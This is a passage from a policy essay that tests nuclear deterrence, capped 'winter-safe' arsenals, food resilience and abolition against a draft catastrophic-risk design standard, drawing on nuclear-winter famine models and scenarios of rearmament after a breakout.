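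For disruption lasting centuries, the verdict is "unproven". The arguments about specialists, fuel and further conflict make such a setback credible, and if an inspector gave it a 2 per cent chance after a large war, deterrence would already exceed the limit. But that estimate would rest on historical comparisons and personal judgement. The National Academies list ocean cooling that could outlast the smoke by decades and the possible onset of long-lasting ice-age conditions, but both are also very uncertain. The draft rules require the operator to prove compliance, so governments could not claim that deterrence meets the standard for disruption lasting centuries.

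Deterrence fails the standard for disruption over decades, and an inspector can conclude this without settling the dispute over soot. Suppose the inspector sees only a one in ten chance that Robock and Toon are broadly right about a large war on cities. If they are, famine would almost certainly kill more than a tenth of humanity, enough by itself to exceed the draft damage threshold. The average conditional severity would then be about 10 per cent, ten times the limit. To find that deterrence meets the standard, the inspector would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that there would be no such famine, and equally sure that power, trade and government would recover within ten years, which the evidence does not support.

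A nuclear exchange that stays limited has a better chance of meeting the standard. One explosion, or the 100 small weapons in Xia's smallest scenario, would fall below the draft thresholds for deaths and food supply, although cascading failures might still do more damage. With 250 weapons of the same size, 14 per cent of the population would be without food after two years. India and Pakistan together had about 350 warheads in January 2025. If they used half, the number of weapons would fall between those two scenarios, and whether the exchange met the standard would depend on the amount of soot, the yields of the weapons and whether other countries continued to trade food.

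The inspector also has to include the chance that the exchange grows, which Rohlfing stresses. If half of all large wars exceeded the damage threshold, a limited exchange that did no unacceptable damage itself could pass only if its chance of becoming a large war were no more than 2 per cent. Leaders would have to stop the escalation at least 49 times out of 50, while under attack and with poor information. A system that kept thousands more warheads ready would not pass just because a small first strike might be survivable.

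## Could deterrence be kept and its worst failure made survivable?

If the nuclear-armed states had only a few dozen warheads between them, a small nuclear war could not grow into a large one, at least until somebody built more. Several writers have therefore looked for an arsenal big enough to deter an attack but too small to ruin civilisation if leaders used all of it.

### Carl Sagan and Richard Turco's threshold

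The astronomer Carl Sagan (not the political scientist Scott Sagan) made the first well-known proposal of this kind in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983). He had just worked with the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco and three others on the study that introduced the idea of nuclear winter. In one of their scenarios, attackers used only 0.8 per cent of the explosive power in the world's strategic arsenals, all of it on cities. Sagan thought even that would probably destroy almost all farming in the northern hemisphere.

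Smoke from burning cities did most of the damage in the study, and fairly small warheads can set a city on fire. He therefore took the number of warheads as the best single measure of the danger, and put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe at very roughly 500 to 2,000. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads at the time. Because the threshold was so uncertain, he advised governments to assume it was below 500 and called for cuts of more than 90 per cent.

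He came close to Rohlfing's principle forty years before she wrote it. He wanted a world where the "climatic catastrophe cannot happen, independent of the vicissitudes of leaders, institutions and machines", and he thought this was possible without giving up deterrence. In the 1950s and 1960s, governments had described arsenals of about a thousand warheads as an unmistakable deterrent, and he expected that with more accurate missiles, far fewer would be enough.

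In 1989 Turco and Carl Sagan proposed limiting each side to a few hundred survivable warheads. They developed the idea in a book the following year under the name "minimum sufficient deterrence". The Los Angeles Times (1990) reviewer found that strategy well reasoned but did not always find the science persuasive. But if "a few hundred" means 300, the two superpowers alone would have 600 warheads, more than the 500 that Sagan had advised governments to stay below.

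Later research also weakens the case for a threshold. In the famine models by Xia's team, harm grows gradually with the number of warheads and becomes enormous well before 2,000. But if the Los Alamos researchers are right that little soot reaches the stratosphere, states could have far more weapons without risking a global famine.

Nuclear winter also affects whether a threat is credible. A government that launched thousands of warheads might starve its own people, so Carl Sagan suggested that the only credible arsenal might be one too small to cause nuclear winter. According to NTI (2023), some policymakers instead treated the horror of nuclear winter as a reason to strengthen deterrence. In deterrence theory, nuclear winter increases the attacker's loss from retaliation but makes retaliation less likely, and the theory does not settle which effect is larger.

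### Winter-safe deterrence

In *Winter-Safe Deterrence* (2015), Seth Baum, co-founder and director of the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, looked for military forces that would satisfy today's nuclear-armed states without risking a nuclear winter or any other global catastrophe. He proposed a worldwide limit of about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons.

He chose the number 50 by judgement rather than calculating it from a model. He started from studies of a war between India and Pakistan with 100 such weapons, including an estimate that it would put two billion people at risk of starvation. He noted that researchers understand the climate much better than they understand how people would cope, and that the estimate left out epidemics and further wars. He thought a permanent collapse of civilisation would be so bad that even a small chance of it is worth avoiding. He therefore set the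 limit well below the smallest war researchers had studied closely, and suggested raising it if further research showed more weapons would be safe.

The number therefore depends mainly on how much caution is appropriate. Xia's team has since estimated that a war with 100 such weapons would leave 255 million people without food, far fewer than two billion. The two figures measure different things, because the earlier study counted people who were already malnourished and would be at risk if food became scarcer. Still, the newer result gives some reason to think a limit of 50 could be raised. It does not address the epidemics and wars that worried Baum, which Xia's team did not model either.

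A total of fifty weapons would allow ten each for five countries or five each for ten. Cimbala and Korb (2024) describe minimum deterrence as arsenals smaller than the American and Russian ones but large enough for sufficient retaliation. Baum found estimates of the number needed ranging from ten survivable weapons per country to 1,700, with most between 100 and 500. Even at ten each, nine countries would need 90 weapons, plus more to replace any lost in a first strike.

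To close this gap, he considered neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation and would start few fires if they exploded high enough, and nuclear explosions at very high altitude, which would destroy electrical equipment over a wide area. He also considered biological weapons that do not spread from person to person. None of these convincingly meets the design standard. An attack on electrical equipment could disable the essential services that the standard is meant to protect. The two kinds of nuclear weapon are safe for the climate only if leaders keep their promise to explode them at altitude, and an inspector has to assume that a leader might not.

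The biological option caused the most obvious difficulty, because a treaty bans biological weapons. *Contemporary Security Policy*, the journal that published the article, held a symposium that included the paper *Discontent with winter-safe deterrence*, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists held a roundtable. In his roundtable contribution, *On winter-safe deterrence and biological weapons*, Baum (2015) granted that the idea might prove infeasible but argued that large nuclear arsenals were dangerous enough to justify examining it. He adds in his *Debate Page* on the dispute that states would ideally not feel any need to threaten each other with mass destruction.

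That is a fair defence of asking the question, but his original article contains a strong reason to reject this answer. He warned that developing non-contagious weapons might make states more likely to develop contagious ones too, which could themselves cause a global catastrophe. The limit on nuclear weapons does not depend on any of these substitutes, so a reader can reject them and still accept the limit.

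### A hundred warheads for each country

In *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities* (2018), Pearce and Denkenberger asked how many nuclear weapons a country could use before the after-effects unacceptably harmed its own people. They made assumptions that favoured the attacker, including that nobody would retaliate.

Their argument begins with the damage 100 warheads would do to the most populous target country, which they concluded would be enough to deter it. They then considered how attacking countries would fare if trade and industry collapsed. The United States should cope better than most attackers because it is rich and has a great deal of farmland, but they concluded that even the United States would suffer unacceptable damage if it used more than 100 weapons. In Michigan Tech's *More Harm Than Good* (2018), Pearce said that if the United States used 1,000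 warheads and nobody retaliated, the after-effects would kill about 50 times as many Americans as the attacks of 11 September 2001, or roughly 150,000 people.

This argument appeals to national self-interest, so it may persuade governments that care little about harm to other countries. But because it rests on self-interest, the limit it gives does not meet the design standard. If all nine nuclear-armed states had 100 warheads each, the world total would be 900, about 93 per cent fewer than in January 2025 but still 18 times Baum's limit. In the models by Xia's team, detonating a little over half of those 900 warheads, at 100 kilotons each, would leave more than a third of the population without food.

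The assumption that nobody retaliates strengthens the case against having more than 100 weapons, because retaliation would only make the attacker's position worse. But it also makes an arsenal of 100 look safer than it is, because in a real war the smoke from both sides' weapons would add up.

### Working out a world cap

A simple formula shows how the main assumptions affect a cap on world arsenals:

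W = S ÷ (c × s)

W is the number of weapons allowed worldwide, S is the most soot that could enter the stratosphere without exceeding the damage threshold, c is the share of weapons that hit cities, and s is the soot from each weapon that hits a city. The formula ignores soot from other targets and, as the draft specification requires, assumes that states use every weapon.

Xia's team estimated that 5 million tonnes of soot would leave 4 per cent of people without food, and 16 million tonnes would leave 14 per cent. Linear interpolation puts the draft threshold for deaths, 10 per cent, at about 12 million tonnes. The team's results also imply that each 15-kiloton weapon that hits a city produces roughly 60,000 tonnes of soot, and each 100-kiloton weapon roughly 150,000 tonnes. The table's figures are rounded down and based on every weapon hitting a city.

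| Soot limit, million tonnes | Yield of each weapon, kilotons | World cap | Weapons per state, nine states | Weapons per state, five states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 | 200 | 22 | 40 |
| 12 | 100 | 80 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 | 83 | 9 | 16 |
| 5 | 100 | 33 | 3 | 6 |

The rows for 12 million tonnes set the limit too high. On the central estimate, a full-scale war at that limit would cause damage right at the threshold. The chance of exceeding the threshold would therefore be roughly even, and the specification allows only a 1 per cent chance. The lower rows leave a margin, but nobody can show that it is large enough.

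The yield of the weapons matters as much as their number. Fifty Hiroshima-sized weapons would produce about 3 million tonnes of soot, but 50 weapons of 100 kilotons would produce about 7.5 million. A treaty based on Baum's limit would therefore have to restrict yields as well.

If only half the weapons hit cities, every cap in the table would double. But inspectors could not rely on this because, as Carl Sagan pointed out, a missile's owners could aim it at a city again an hour after inspectors had checked its coordinates. The amount of soot per weapon could make a larger difference. If cities produced a tenth as much as Xia's team assumed, the smallest cap would rise from 33 weapons to about 330. Research on urban fires could therefore change the answer more than research on any other input.

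The world cap stays the same however many states have nuclear weapons, so each state gets fewer weapons as more states acquire them. A new nuclear-armed state would have to persuade the others to give up some of theirs, or the total would exceed the cap.

### Objections to small arsenals

The most common military objection is that small forces invite a first strike, because an attacker has a better chance of destroying all of ten warheads than all of a thousand. But even if an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten separate warheads, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one survives. That should deter most governments if they expect any surviving warheads to be used in retaliation. If missile defences could stop half of the surviving warheads, the chance that at least one gets through would fall to 40 per cent.

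This calculation assumes that the attacker has to find each warhead separately. If all ten were on one submarine, the attacker would need to find only the submarine. How states deploy their warheads therefore matters more as arsenals shrink. If it takes two warheads to destroy a missile silo, an attacker would need 20 to destroy ten single-warhead missiles, but only four to destroy two missiles carrying the same ten warheads between them. If both sides were limited to ten warheads, the first attack would be impossible with nuclear weapons alone, while the second would be easy. For this reason Carl Sagan thought it might be essential to remove multiple warheads from missiles as arsenals shrank.

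China's history is some evidence that small forces can deter. For about two decades until the early 2000s, China had only around 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. But nobody knows whether those missiles prevented an attack, because the United States may never have wanted to attack. Baum acknowledged that inspectors who checked that a country had only ten warheads might also learn where they were, a problem China did not have.

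The reductions could be dangerous. While arsenals were shrinking, one side might be able to destroy almost all of the other's silos without using enough warheads to cause a nuclear winter. Carl Sagan proposed that each side keep a retaliatory force that could survive such an attack, and reduce that force last. He also suggested that adversaries help each other build these forces, since each would be safer if the other did not fear a surprise attack.

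Small arsenals would also encourage states to aim at cities, because a government with only ten warheads cannot destroy an opponent's military forces. Aiming at cities would probably violate the law of armed conflict, and it would increase the soot from each weapon. Xia's team modelled a war with 250 weapons of the same yield as those in its largest war. The smaller war used 94 per cent fewer weapons but produced only 75 per cent less soot. The comparison is rough because the wars involve different countries, but it suggests that cutting arsenals reduces the damage by a smaller percentage than the number of weapons.

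Baum replied that a nuclear winter would harm vastly more people than attacks on a few cities, so there could be a humanitarian case for aiming at cities if that allowed much smaller arsenals. He called this controversial and wanted further debate. His comparison supports having fewer weapons, but it does not justify threatening the people in those cities.

Nye's crystal ball gives a reason to worry about conventional war, because leaders who foresaw losing a few cities, but not their whole country, might take more risks. Baum accepted that less destructive weapons might lead to more frequent wars. He judged that humanity would still be better off with those wars than with a smaller chance of a war from which it might never recover, but admitted that this would be little comfort to the people those wars killed.

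The design standard only partly supports his judgement. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the world's population, well below the draft threshold of 10 per cent, so a conventional war on that scale might not count as a catastrophic failure. A government would still have good reason to prevent it. The standard therefore cannot be the only test of a small arsenal, because it would give no weight to tens of millions of extra deaths.

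The hardest objection to answer is that states can rebuild. A cap limits the weapons that exist when a war begins, but countries that have lost several cities would have a strong motive to make more. Baum conceded that a war with 50 weapons could start an arms race and then a larger nuclear war. States could slow this by destroying the nuclear material along with the warheads. The diplomat George Kennan and the retired admiral Noel Gayler had suggested handing over the fission triggers of dismantled weapons to an international authority, which would use them up as fuel in nuclear power plants. A country would then have to produce new material before it could build many new weapons. It would still have the knowledge and the factories, though, and a cap would leave each nuclear-armed state with experienced weapons designers and a legal reason to keep them.

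### Making societies better able to absorb a failure

States could also limit the damage by preparing for it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of protection. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows people to survive if it does. For extinction to occur, all three have to fail:

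P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, once started) × P(it kills everyone, once global)

Halving any one of these probabilities halves the risk, so Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers.

The same formula works for the design standard if the damage threshold replaces extinction. The first probability is then how often the system fails, and the other two, for response and resilience, multiply to give the conditional severity. A system would meet the draft limit of 1 per cent if one failure in ten became global and one global failure in ten exceeded the damage threshold. If half of all failures became global, societies would have to keep the damage below the threshold in 98 per cent of those.

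Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier layers have already failed. A war that escalated because communications had broken down would also leave governments less able to distribute food. Engineers who estimated each layer's strength under peacetime conditions would therefore overestimate the strength of the whole defence.

Food is the easiest part of resilience to quantify. Feeding eight billion people the 1,911 kilocalories a day that Xia's team took as the minimum would require about 1.6 billion tonnes of grain a year. The world has had roughly 900 million tonnes in store in recent years, less than seven months' supply even if governments shared it perfectly. After the smallest war in the study, crop production fell by 7 per cent over five years. Existing stocks could cover that loss, about 200 million tonnes of grain a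 year, for about four years. After the largest war, replacing four fifths of everyone's food for five years would take about seven times the world's stocks.

Storage could therefore help a great deal after a small war, but people would need new sources of food after a large one. Florian Jehn and colleagues (2024), in *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, modelled how seaweed would grow in a nuclear winter. They found that it could still grow in tropical seas, and that within 9 to 14 months farmers could produce the equivalent of 45 per cent of the world's demand for human food, though part of this would be animal feed and biofuel. The main limit was how quickly people could build seaweed farms.

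The result is encouraging, but like other plans for emergency food it depends on working industry and trade. It also assumes that people act quickly, and nobody has built seaweed farms on anything like that scale. Trials before a war, with stores of rope and seed stock, would make the estimate much more useful. Without them, an inspector should not give a government credit for the modelled food.

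Preparation can also create political problems. Carl Sagan criticised large government shelters because they would be enormously expensive, could be destabilising, and would protect only the countries that were fighting. Emergency food plans are less open to this criticism if they cover other countries too. They would also be useful after a large volcanic eruption. The 1815 eruption of Tambora cooled the world by about half a degree, and major food shortages followed the next year.

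Baum suggested that nuclear-armed states might pay for such preparations in exchange for keeping their weapons. Their payment would be a fair contribution, but for large arsenals it would not be enough to meet the design standard. He expected that prepared societies might avoid permanent collapse but would still face about ten very hard years. The draft specification allows at most ten years to restore essential services, so even if the preparations worked as he expected, recovery would come close to exceeding that limit.

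Resilience would help more if combined with a cap. If the world had only a few dozen weapons, stored grain and continued trade could make up for the lost harvests, and most countries would still have power stations, ports and governments they could use to help. The cap keeps the loss small enough for the stocks to last, and the stocks provide a margin if each weapon produces more soot than expected.

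### Does the standard require abolition?

The design standard does not by itself require states to abolish nuclear weapons. If the world had only 50 nuclear weapons of 15 kilotons each, using all of them would cause direct deaths and crop losses well below the draft thresholds. Such a war would still be a horrifying disaster, but its immediate effects would probably not cause decades of disruption to civilisation.

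The system would not yet pass. An inspector would also have to be confident that survivors would not rebuild large arsenals, and that essential services could recover despite the shock to finance, trade and computer networks. The evidence on both is too thin to show that the system meets a limit of 1 per cent, so the verdict would be "unproven". An arrangement that allowed 100 warheads per country would fail, because even modest confidence in the climate research would put the average severity of using 900 warheads above the limit.

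The standard therefore rules out any arsenal that today's nuclear-armed states would accept, except possibly North Korea's. Even that arsenal, about 50 warheads in January 2025, would use up the allowance for the whole world. Governments that want to keep deterrence and meet the standard would have to rely on perhaps three to nine warheads each. Arguing that they should give up even these weapons requires a further claim, either that no cap would hold in a crisis or that it is wrong to threaten a city even once.

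## Would a world without nuclear weapons meet the standard?

A ban on nuclear weapons would meet the design standard only if civilisation could survive the ban's failure. A ban that held would prevent nuclear war, but the inspector assumed that deterrence would fail and has to assume that a ban will fail too. A government might hide a few warheads, build new ones in secret, or openly leave the treaty in the middle of a war.

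### Rohlfing's ban and the Horizon 2045 project

Rohlfing proposes a legal prohibition on nuclear weapons and strict control of dual-use technology, meaning equipment and materials with both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a ban on weapons alone would leave countries with much of what they need to make them. She also wants institutions that can verify and enforce the prohibition, and expects the work to take a generation or more.

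She argues that the technical capacity to police such a ban did not exist seventy years ago but does now. Her evidence includes the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the worldwide network of stations that detects nuclear tests, the New START treaty and the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. She thinks the main obstacle is a lack of political will. Two of these agreements have since ended. New START expired in February 2026, and the Iran agreement, which the United States left in 2018, broke down completely in 2025. Both had working inspections and collapsed for political reasons, which fits her diagnosis but also means that good monitoring is not enough to keep an agreement in force.

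The Nuclear Threat Initiative is developing the idea through Horizon 2045, a 25-year project to end reliance on nuclear weapons. According to its *Horizon 2045*, the organisation founded the project in 2019 with N Square and the Center for Complexity at the Rhode Island School of Design. The team began by mapping the beliefs, rules and incentives that keep nuclear arsenals in place, to find where a small change might have a large effect.

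Horizon 2045's *Theory of Change* describes the goal as a move from a "threat-based" to a "control-based" system. The new system would need international law against nuclear weapons, global and regional institutions, and technology to track nuclear material from production to disposal. Private companies and the public would help monitor governments. Leaders would also have to believe that the weapons' risks outweigh their benefits. Horizon 2045 leaves the details to a later phase.

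The team will have to settle what happens when the controls fail. It criticises deterrence as a bet that leaders will behave predictably and that systems will never break. Yet it calls a lasting ban feasible if controls can ensure that nobody "ever again" uses nuclear technology for weapons, which is a bet of the same kind. It also wants states to be confident that others will quickly detect and deal with cheating, but it does not say what they would do if the cheater already had ten bombs.

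### A plan from 1946 that allowed for collapse

In March 1946, when the United States was still the only country with the bomb, five consultants to the State Department proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, rejected the simpler idea of letting each country run its own plants under inspection. It cited an estimate that a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors to look for bad faith. Under the proposal, only the Authority could lawfully mine or separate uranium, so any national mine or separation plant would itself be a warning.

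The consultants' third criterion required that if the plan failed, or "the whole international situation" collapsed, a nation such as the United States would "still be in a relatively secure position, compared to any other nation". The consultants wanted no country to be at a disadvantage after a collapse, but this criterion did not limit the damage that all of them might suffer, so two countries that rebuilt equal arsenals and destroyed each other would still have met it.

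They proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among the main countries. They accepted that no international guard could protect a plant from the host country's army. But if one government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals could seize those on theirs and would not fall behind. Each government could foresee this, so it would have less to gain from a seizure. To limit damage more directly, the consultants also wanted stocks of bomb material kept as small as possible and, where practicable, "denatured", or mixed with other isotopes to make them unsuitable for bombs. Denaturing proved less useful for plutonium than they had hoped. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from plutonium that it later described as reactor-grade.

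The balance would also have taken years to arrive. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, tells American readers in its chapter on the transition that if the plan broke down early, the United States would still have its facilities and be "in a favorable position". The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection while its rival kept that lead. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made the plan harder to accept by demanding that no country be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the amended plan, according to *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's page on Acheson (1946).

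### Would states race to rearm?

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped create deterrence theory, thought that advocates of abolition had hardly considered how a disarmed world would behave in a crisis. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) pointed out that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, and that a government at war then invented, built and used them. A government in a disarmed world would only have to build them, because they have already been invented. The United States took about five years to make its first two weapons, but he guessed that India, which had already made some, might need a few weeks or less.

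He therefore thought that what matters about a disarmed country is how many weapons it could make and how soon, and that asking whether it "has" the bomb is misleading. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, and inspectors might never find it unless somebody talked. He argued that a responsible government would make sure it could get such material in a crisis, and would have to assume that others had done the same.

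If war then seemed likely, each government would fear being second to rearm. The first to finish a few weapons could attack its rivals' laboratories and demand surrender, or threaten to attack unless they let its inspectors in. Schelling concluded that a dozen or more countries might keep plans for rearmament on high alert, with targets already chosen, so that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". He also saw a less violent possibility, that all sides might hurriedly agree to rearm and build small deterrent forces under the inspections already in place.

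Part of his argument is out of date. He compared the disarmed world with what he called the "nuclear quiet" of 2009, when he saw no arms race coming and expected large American and Russian cuts. States in a disarmed world may be just as nervous as he feared, but New START is gone and states are modernising their arsenals, so the nuclear-armed world is now worse than the one he described.

The writer Jonathan Schell found the same fact, that people will always know how to build the bomb, reassuring. In *The Abolition* (1984), he argued that a country that broke a ban would gain no lasting advantage, because other countries would soon build new arsenals too. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, quotes his summary: "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." Schell wanted the treaty to permit and regulate preparations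 for rearmament, so that countries could respond quickly. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that this all but negated his earlier ideals, since the world would still live under nuclear deterrence.

The reviewer was right about the logic, but Schell's version is less dangerous in one respect. Today a leader can order a launch within minutes of a false alarm. A leader with only a factory would first have to order weeks or months of work, which would leave time to discover the mistake. Schelling would reply that nobody would wait calmly if the first country to finish would win. Which of them is right depends on whether a country that came second could still retaliate. A head start would be worth little if that country could hide its factories and protect a few weapons from attack, but a great deal if its rival's first ten weapons could destroy everything it needed to rebuild.

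Keeping that capacity is also hard. Ford notes that skilled people retire, laboratories lose practice, and inspectors may be unable to tell permitted preparations from the start of a violation. He still thinks the capacity to rebuild can help states reduce their arsenals, even if it proves unworkable once they have no nuclear weapons.

### Detecting a violation and responding to it

Inspectors have verified disarmament before, on a small scale. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990, and IAEA inspectors later checked its production records and found no sign that it had kept any material back. Carlson (2018), in *Verifying the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons and Providing Assurance against Breakout*, argues that inspectors of a global ban could build on IAEA safeguards and on American and Russian arms control, because many of the tasks are similar.

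A large arsenal is harder to account for. When the US Department of Energy published its plutonium records in 1996, it found 2.8 tonnes less in stock than the records implied. Measurement errors and material stuck in old equipment probably explain most of the difference, but that much plutonium would be enough for 350 bombs at the IAEA's working figure of 8 kilograms each. Inspectors in a disarmed world could not tell from records alone whether a gap that large was due to a hidden stockpile, so they would also have to rely on intelligence and whistle-blowers.

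In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, the most detailed study of these problems, George Perkovich and James Acton (2009) accept the goal of abolition and ask how states could reach it safely. Every country with reactors, enrichment plants, uranium reserves or even ports that handle nuclear shipments would have to accept more intrusive inspections than it does today. These countries would also have to enforce the rules faster and more firmly than states usually do.

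They answer the objection that nobody can "disinvent" the bomb by pointing out that nobody can disinvent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) either, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, yet states prohibited them with great benefit. Events since they wrote in 2009 have made the comparison more useful. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about six years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The ban had failed, but people repaired it before the failure did much harm. Six years was an acceptable delay for CFCs, but a nuclear ban needs much earlier detection and a much stronger response, because a secret supply of bombs, unlike one of CFCs, gives its owner power over other countries.

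Perkovich and Acton consider responding to a violation the harder part. In its summary of an event on their study, the Carnegie Endowment (2008) explains that verification will never be completely accurate, so policymakers should pay most attention to enforcement. Perkovich and Acton repeated the point in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010), after hearing from their critics. The United Nations Security Council would probably lead enforcement, but its five permanent members could veto action against themselves. India would be unlikely to give up its weapons and then submit to the veto of five former nuclear powers, so they suggest that it might need a permanent seat with a veto. That could bring India into the agreement, but it would also add a sixth country that the Council could not punish.

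Schell, in *The Power of Abolition*, noticed that their study barely covers violations by a great power. If Russia broke the ban, he wrote, other countries could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms. He was still optimistic, because he thought great powers that had staked their own safety on abolition would unite against smaller violators. But in the worst case, a violation by a great power, the only way to enforce the ban would be to rearm.

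Iran is a recent warning about enforcement against a weaker state. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. The bombing damaged the sites, but Iran then suspended cooperation, and for months inspectors could not verify where the uranium was.

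### One breakout, step by step

Suppose a former nuclear-armed state starts to lose a conventional war. On day 0, its leaders decide to build weapons from plutonium the state has hidden for years. They finish the first weapon on day 30 and another every ten days after that. Other governments discover the work on day 60. These figures are illustrative but not extreme. Schelling's guess for India was faster, and the IAEA assumes that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. The agency aims to detect the loss of such metal within a month, but only if it already knew about the metal.

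The violator keeps its monopoly until another country finishes a weapon. If the violation is discovered on day 60 and the others need 60 more days, the monopoly ends on day 120, when the violator has ten weapons. It would end with the violator holding four weapons if discovery were immediate, and 22 if discovery took six months. The table keeps discovery at day 60 and varies how ready the other countries are. Its last column gives the time until five countries have built 40 weapons each, or 200 in total. On the central estimate from the famine models by Xia's team, 200 Hiroshima-sized weapons used on cities would kill at least 10 per cent of humanity, which is the draft threshold.

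| Readiness of other countries | Speed of rearmament after discovery | Violator's weapons when its monopoly ends | Time from discovery to 200 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories dismantled, material removed | First weapon after a year, then one a month | 40 | More than 4 years |
| Some factories and material kept | First weapon after 60 days, then one every ten days | 10 | 15 months |
| Weapons stored in parts | First weapon after 14 days, then one a day | 5 | Less than 2 months |

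The last row assumes slower rebuilding than some actual proposals would allow. Ford cites a 1993 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which describes a scenario where major powers could rebuild many hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, within months.

Greater readiness shortens the violator's monopoly, as Schell intended, but it also shortens the time before the world has enough weapons to ruin itself. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan had the same conflict, because the plants that reassured each country would also have helped it to rearm. A government worried mainly about blackmail would choose the bottom row, but the top one does better by the design standard because the worst damage takes longest to become possible. The figure of 40 weapons in the top row is also based on the violator having hidden 320 kilograms of plutonium, which inspectors might find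 more easily than 80 kilograms.

Even if the violator used every weapon it had, the breakout itself would cause terrible damage, but the direct deaths and crop losses would stay well below the draft thresholds. In the smallest war Xia's team modelled, each Hiroshima-sized weapon killed about 270,000 people directly. At that rate, ten weapons would kill 2.7 million people and 40 would kill about 11 million. Forty would produce about 2 million tonnes of soot, two fifths of the amount in that war. By comparison, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons would kill 164 million people directly and could leave 2.5 billion without food. Five hundred is about an eighth of the number of warheads that were on missiles or at bomber bases in January 2025.

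A breakout would therefore threaten civilisation mainly through the race that followed it. Suppose that one breakout in five led several countries to build large arsenals, that one such race in ten ended in a war that used most of them, and that half of those wars exceeded the damage threshold. These multiply to a conditional severity of 1 per cent, exactly the draft limit. If half of the races ended in such a war, it would be 5 per cent. Nobody has evidence to show which case is more realistic, since no country has ever broken a global ban on nuclear weapons.

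The draft specification also requires the inspector to assume that the whole system collapses. For a world without nuclear weapons, the worst outcome is that states rebuild their arsenals and return to deterrence permanently. At Rohlfing's estimated risk of half a per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe would reach the 1 per cent limit after two years and 22 per cent after fifty. A ban that collapsed permanently would therefore fail the standard for the same reason deterrence does. A ban could pass only if states could restore it quickly, or if its collapse left them with something safer than today's arsenals.

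### Would great-power war return?

Defenders of deterrence also object that a ban, even if nobody cheated, would remove the fear that Nye credits with helping to keep the great powers at peace since 1945. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period "the long peace" in 1986 and gave nuclear weapons part of the credit. The political scientist John Mueller replied in 1988 that the weapons were essentially irrelevant. He thought the peace would have held without them because people remembered the Second World War and both superpowers were fairly content with its outcome.

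Statisticians disagree about whether the absence of war between great powers since 1945 is unusual, and the answer depends largely on which earlier wars they count. One reasonable list has six such wars in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945, or one about every 22 years. If wars had continued to occur at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 81 years since would be about 2 per cent. But if only the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars count, the rate is roughly one every 50 years, and the chance of such a gap is about 20 per cent. The starting date is also debatable, because American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953.

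The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war had declined for reasons that had little to do with nuclear weapons. In a 2018 analysis of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset found that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out clearly from the earlier pattern. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no sign in *Only the Dead* (2019) that wars had become less likely to grow once they started. These results do not prove that the long peace is luck, because large wars are so rare that a real change could go unnoticed for a century.

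Comparing pairs of countries has not settled the matter either. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus found that two nuclear-armed states were much less likely to fight a war with each other. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reworked the analysis in 2015 and calculated that his method implausibly implied such pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. They found no significant difference when they used methods better suited to very rare events. There are few such pairs, and they differ from other pairs in many ways besides their weapons. It is reasonable to think that nuclear weapons have made leaders more careful, but we cannot tell from these statistics how many wars that care has prevented.

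Under the design standard, a conventional world war would count as a harm that the ban had failed to prevent. However, a war that killed the same share of humanity as the Second World War, nearly 250 million people today, would fall below the draft threshold. Schelling raised a more serious problem for a ban: such a war is also the most likely reason to rearm.

As a rough comparison, suppose that without nuclear weapons the great powers fought once every 50 years, and that half of all nuclear wars with rebuilt arsenals exceeded the damage threshold. The earlier worked example gave deterrence a failure rate of half a per cent a year, with half of the failures exceeding that threshold. On these figures, the ban would be as dangerous to civilisation as deterrence only if about a quarter of great-power wars ended in nuclear war. Somebody who shares Schelling's fears might find a quarter believable.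 Even if the share were much lower, the ban would reduce the risk to civilisation in exchange for about four great-power wars in two centuries, which many people would consider a bad trade.

### The political order a ban would need

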